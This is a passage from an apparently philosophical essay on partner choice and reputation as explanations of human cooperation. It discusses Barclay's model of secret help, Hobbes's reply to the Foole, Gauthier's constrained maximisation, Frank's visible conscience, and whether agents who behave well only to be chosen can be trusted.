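In this example, though, partner choice adds little to the reasons for helping in public. Even if Ann could not replace Bob, she should give up as much as 9 when *d* is 1, because Bob would stop cooperating if she refused. The model also leaves out much of what earlier sections meant by partner choice. Its agents can replace partners they have lost, but they never leave a disappointing partner or compete to be the most helpful. Barclay expects more observers to strengthen the incentive to look cooperative, so the model may understate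 how much partner choice encourages visible help.

Its prediction about secret help has some experimental support. Barclay describes experiments, conducted with Pleasant, in which people played a prisoner's dilemma and could help their partner anonymously between rounds. They helped a cooperative partner more often when this kept the partner in the game than when it only raised the partner's earnings. They were also less willing to keep a partner in the game when a good alternative was available. They behaved as though they valued having the partner around, which is different from valuing the partner's welfare.

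### Hobbes and the Foole

Philosophers have long argued about whether self-interest is a good enough reason to be honest. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes replies to a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes considers only agreements that some power can enforce, or in which the other side has already done its part. The trust game fits the latter case, because the second player already holds the first player's money.

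Hobbes answers that nobody can stay safe alone, so everyone needs allies. A person who breaks agreements and declares this reasonable can enter a society only "by the error of them that receive him". Others may make that error, but it isn't reasonable to stake one's life on it. This is a partner-choice argument, because the threat is exclusion rather than revenge.

The weakness is that a sensible cheat wouldn't declare anything. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes’s Claim Against the 'Fool'*, argues that the Foole most worth considering is a covert one who cheats selectively over the long term. Such a Foole may be able to predict other people's errors fairly well, especially since news of bad conduct takes time to spread.

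Suppose cheating gains the covert Foole 1 if nobody finds out and loses him 99 if somebody does. He gains on average only if the chance of discovery is below 1%, so he has very little room for error. If the real chance is 2%, each attempt loses him 1 on average, as much as he hoped to gain.

Hobbes could treat exclusion as almost fatal, but most modern cheats can move to another town or open another account. If they gain 1 when undetected and lose 4 when discovered, they come out ahead on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. I think Hobbes's argument therefore supports honesty as a good general policy, but it can't rule out exceptions, which are more common where exclusion is mild.

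Hobbes also doesn't think that keeping agreements out of prudence makes a person just. He writes that someone who refrains from wrongdoing out of fear is still unrighteous, because the apparent benefit shapes their will. Just actions make a person only "guiltless". By this standard, the karate club members who raised their trust levels to 30 are guiltless at best. They would drop to zero, as the agent at the centre of the star does, if their invitations no longer depended on their conduct.

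### Dispositions that others can read

The covert Foole's plan depends on hiding what he is like. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits it most. A constrained maximiser gives up the chance to exploit others if it expects them to do the same, so that they can reach a fair outcome that is better for everyone. Gauthier argues that constrained maximisers can expect to do better, provided they are what philosophers call translucent, meaning that others can partly see what they are like.

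The earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both keep faith, 1 each if both cheat, 5 and 0 if only one cheats) shows how well others must be able to see. Let *r* be the share of constrained agents. Two of them recognise each other with probability *p* and cooperate, and otherwise both cheat. With probability *q*, a constrained agent mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and gets exploited. The average payoffs are then

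constrained: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward: 1 + 4*rq*.

Constrained agents do better than straightforward agents if *p*/*q* is greater than 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*). With half the population constrained, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, constrained agents average 1.7 and straightforward agents average 1.4. If only one agent in ten is constrained, constrained agents do worse, averaging 0.98 against 1.08. They would come out ahead under less favorable conditions if they could refuse to play with strangers they distrusted and look for someone else.

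The calculation holds everyone else's disposition fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument works only for one actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are rational too, they are also choosing their dispositions, so the newcomer can't take *r* as given.

According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire a disposition to keep agreements because having it benefits the agent, and that once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. A critic can accept the first claim and reject the second. It may be worthwhile to become an agent that keeps agreements, but once the partner has kept their side of the bargain, the agent still gains more by cheating.

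Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, avoids this difficulty by letting people's wants change. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush is a great advantage when others are deciding whether to trust you.

In the trust game, for instance, a second player holding $40 could keep it all or return $15 and keep $25. Suppose the guilt of keeping everything would feel as bad to this player as losing $20. Keeping the $40 is then worth only $20 to them, so they prefer to return the $15. A first player who can see this will send the money, and the second ends up with $25 instead of the $10 they would have had without trust. The second player still wants to return the $15 after receiving the money, so no further explanation is needed for why they keep faith.

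The advantage depends on the conscience being visible. If the first player would have sent the money anyway, having a conscience only costs its owner $15. Someone who could blush convincingly without feeling any guilt would do best and leave with $40.

Capraro and Halpern (2016) explain cooperation without assuming a conscience. They study players who believe that others may detect their switch to cheating, for example by sensing guilt. In the table above, mutual cooperation brings a player 3. If the other player would notice a switch and cheat as well with probability *x*, switching brings an average of 5 − 4*x*. This is less than 3 if *x* is above one half, so the player stays honest, but only because dishonesty is hard to hide.

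### Can competition produce a real conscience?

*A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) proposes that partner choice may explain why people have a moral sense. In this account, morality is an adaptation to an environment in which people competed to be chosen for ventures that benefit both sides. People who offered less than others found no partners, and those who offered more were exploited, so the best strategy was to treat others impartially and share costs and benefits equally. As evidence, the paper cites economic games in which people divide resources impartially and take effort and talent into account.

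Competition can also produce unequal sharing, because it favours whichever side has more alternatives. In the star network, it favoured the centre, because the outer agents had to compete for its invitations. The account therefore works best if the people who shaped our moral sense had roughly similar opportunities to choose other partners.

A clever person could share equally without caring about fairness. Baumard and colleagues reply that caring about fairness may be the most efficient way to seem reliable. People who only calculate often cheat when they shouldn't, and a single mistake can ruin a reputation built up over years. Heintz and colleagues add that people who choose partners carefully pay attention to motives, since someone who was generous for selfish reasons is less likely to be generous next time. If these people read motives well, being sincere is the best way to look sincere.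 The drawback is that a sincere person will sometimes be honest when it brings no benefit.

This seems to conflict with Barclay's model, in which partner choice weakens the reasons for helping in secret. Both can hold if people sometimes find out about secret refusals. Suppose Ann's private refusal to help Bob becomes known with probability *s*. The condition for help that others see then applies, with *sd* in place of *d*. If *s* is 0.1 and everyone holds the refusal against her, Ann should give up as much as 1.72 to help him when he is hard to replace and 1.08 when he is easy to replace.

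Even a small chance of exposure therefore gives Ann a much better reason to help an easily replaced partner, since without that chance she should give up no more than 0.1. But easy replacement still makes her less helpful unless *sd* is above one half, so competition for partners favours helping in private only where secrets are hard to keep. Barclay likewise reports that the main result holds when observability varies by degree.

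People's conduct suggests that others read them imperfectly. Some participants in experiments fake generosity until a partner has chosen them. Heintz and colleagues also discuss experiments in which people cheat when they have a clear incentive, but only by small margins. They explain that people want to look like good partners to themselves as well as to others. People who want this judge their own conduct much as a watchful partner would, so they limit their cheating even when it is secret, but they can still cheat a little without losing their self-respect. This explanation doesn't require a separate preference for fairness.

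Conduct that looks principled may also be self-interested. People often turn down an unfair deal that would profit them, so they seem to give up money to uphold fairness. Rauwolf and Bryson (2018), in *Expectations of Fairness and Trust Co-Evolve in Environments of Partial Information*, simulate investors who choose among several partners but know how much they would get back from only some of them. Suppose the investment triples, one partner is known to return 40% of the total, and strangers return 50% on average. Each unit invested brings back 1.2 from the known partner and an expected 1.5 from a stranger. An investor who cares only about profit would therefore refuse the unfair partner and choose a stranger.

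The help people give to strangers when nobody seems to be watching is just as hard to interpret. *Why humans might help strangers* gives several rival explanations. People may be following habits that evolved in small groups where no encounter was truly anonymous, or they may be wrong about whether anyone is watching. Helping may also be a way to find out which strangers would make good partners. Blind habit can't fully explain the behavior, because people help less when their conduct is private or the relationship is about to end.

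### What "without altruism" can mean

What caused a disposition to spread is a separate question from what motivates the people who have it. Parental love presumably spread because loved children were more likely to survive, but a parent sitting up with a sick child is thinking about the child, not about future descendants. Similarly, a sense of fairness could have spread because it attracted partners, and the people who have it could still care about fairness for its own sake.

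"Without altruism" therefore means that the explanation doesn't rely on altruism. The agents that partner choice produces may still be sincerely kind, or they may be calculating, as they are in the trust network.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an agent behaves well because it cares about its partner or because it wants to be chosen. If Bob falls ill while others are watching, a calculating Ann and a caring Ann may both help him and have the same trust level. If nobody is watching and Bob is easy to replace, only the caring Ann helps.

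A sceptic will say that only the caring Ann is trustworthy, because part of the point of trusting someone is that you can stop checking on them. The usual reply is that partners need good conduct, not good motives. That seems right when a customer can soon tell whether a product works, but much less so with a doctor or a friend whose failures might never be discovered. Motives also matter when circumstances change. A calculating agent may start cheating as soon as honesty no longer benefits them, as sellers did at the end of Huck and colleagues' markets, while a sincere person doesn't suddenly lose their conscience.

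I agree with the sceptic that an agent that behaves well only to be chosen shouldn't be called trustworthy, but I think partner selection is still valuable. Most dealings leave some evidence of how the agent behaved, and in those, an agent that stands to lose its partners may be reliable enough.

Barclay suggests some signs that a partner really values you. One is help that you discover only by accident. Others are legal contracts, living together and slow courtship, all of which make it harder to switch partners. These commitments both reveal and create a stake in the other person's welfare. If Ann can no longer easily replace Bob, even a calculating Ann has a reason to look after him in secret. Barclay also suggests looking at how someone's other partners are doing. If they are all doing better than the help you can see would explain, that person may be helping them in secret, or may just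 be good at attracting partners who need little help.
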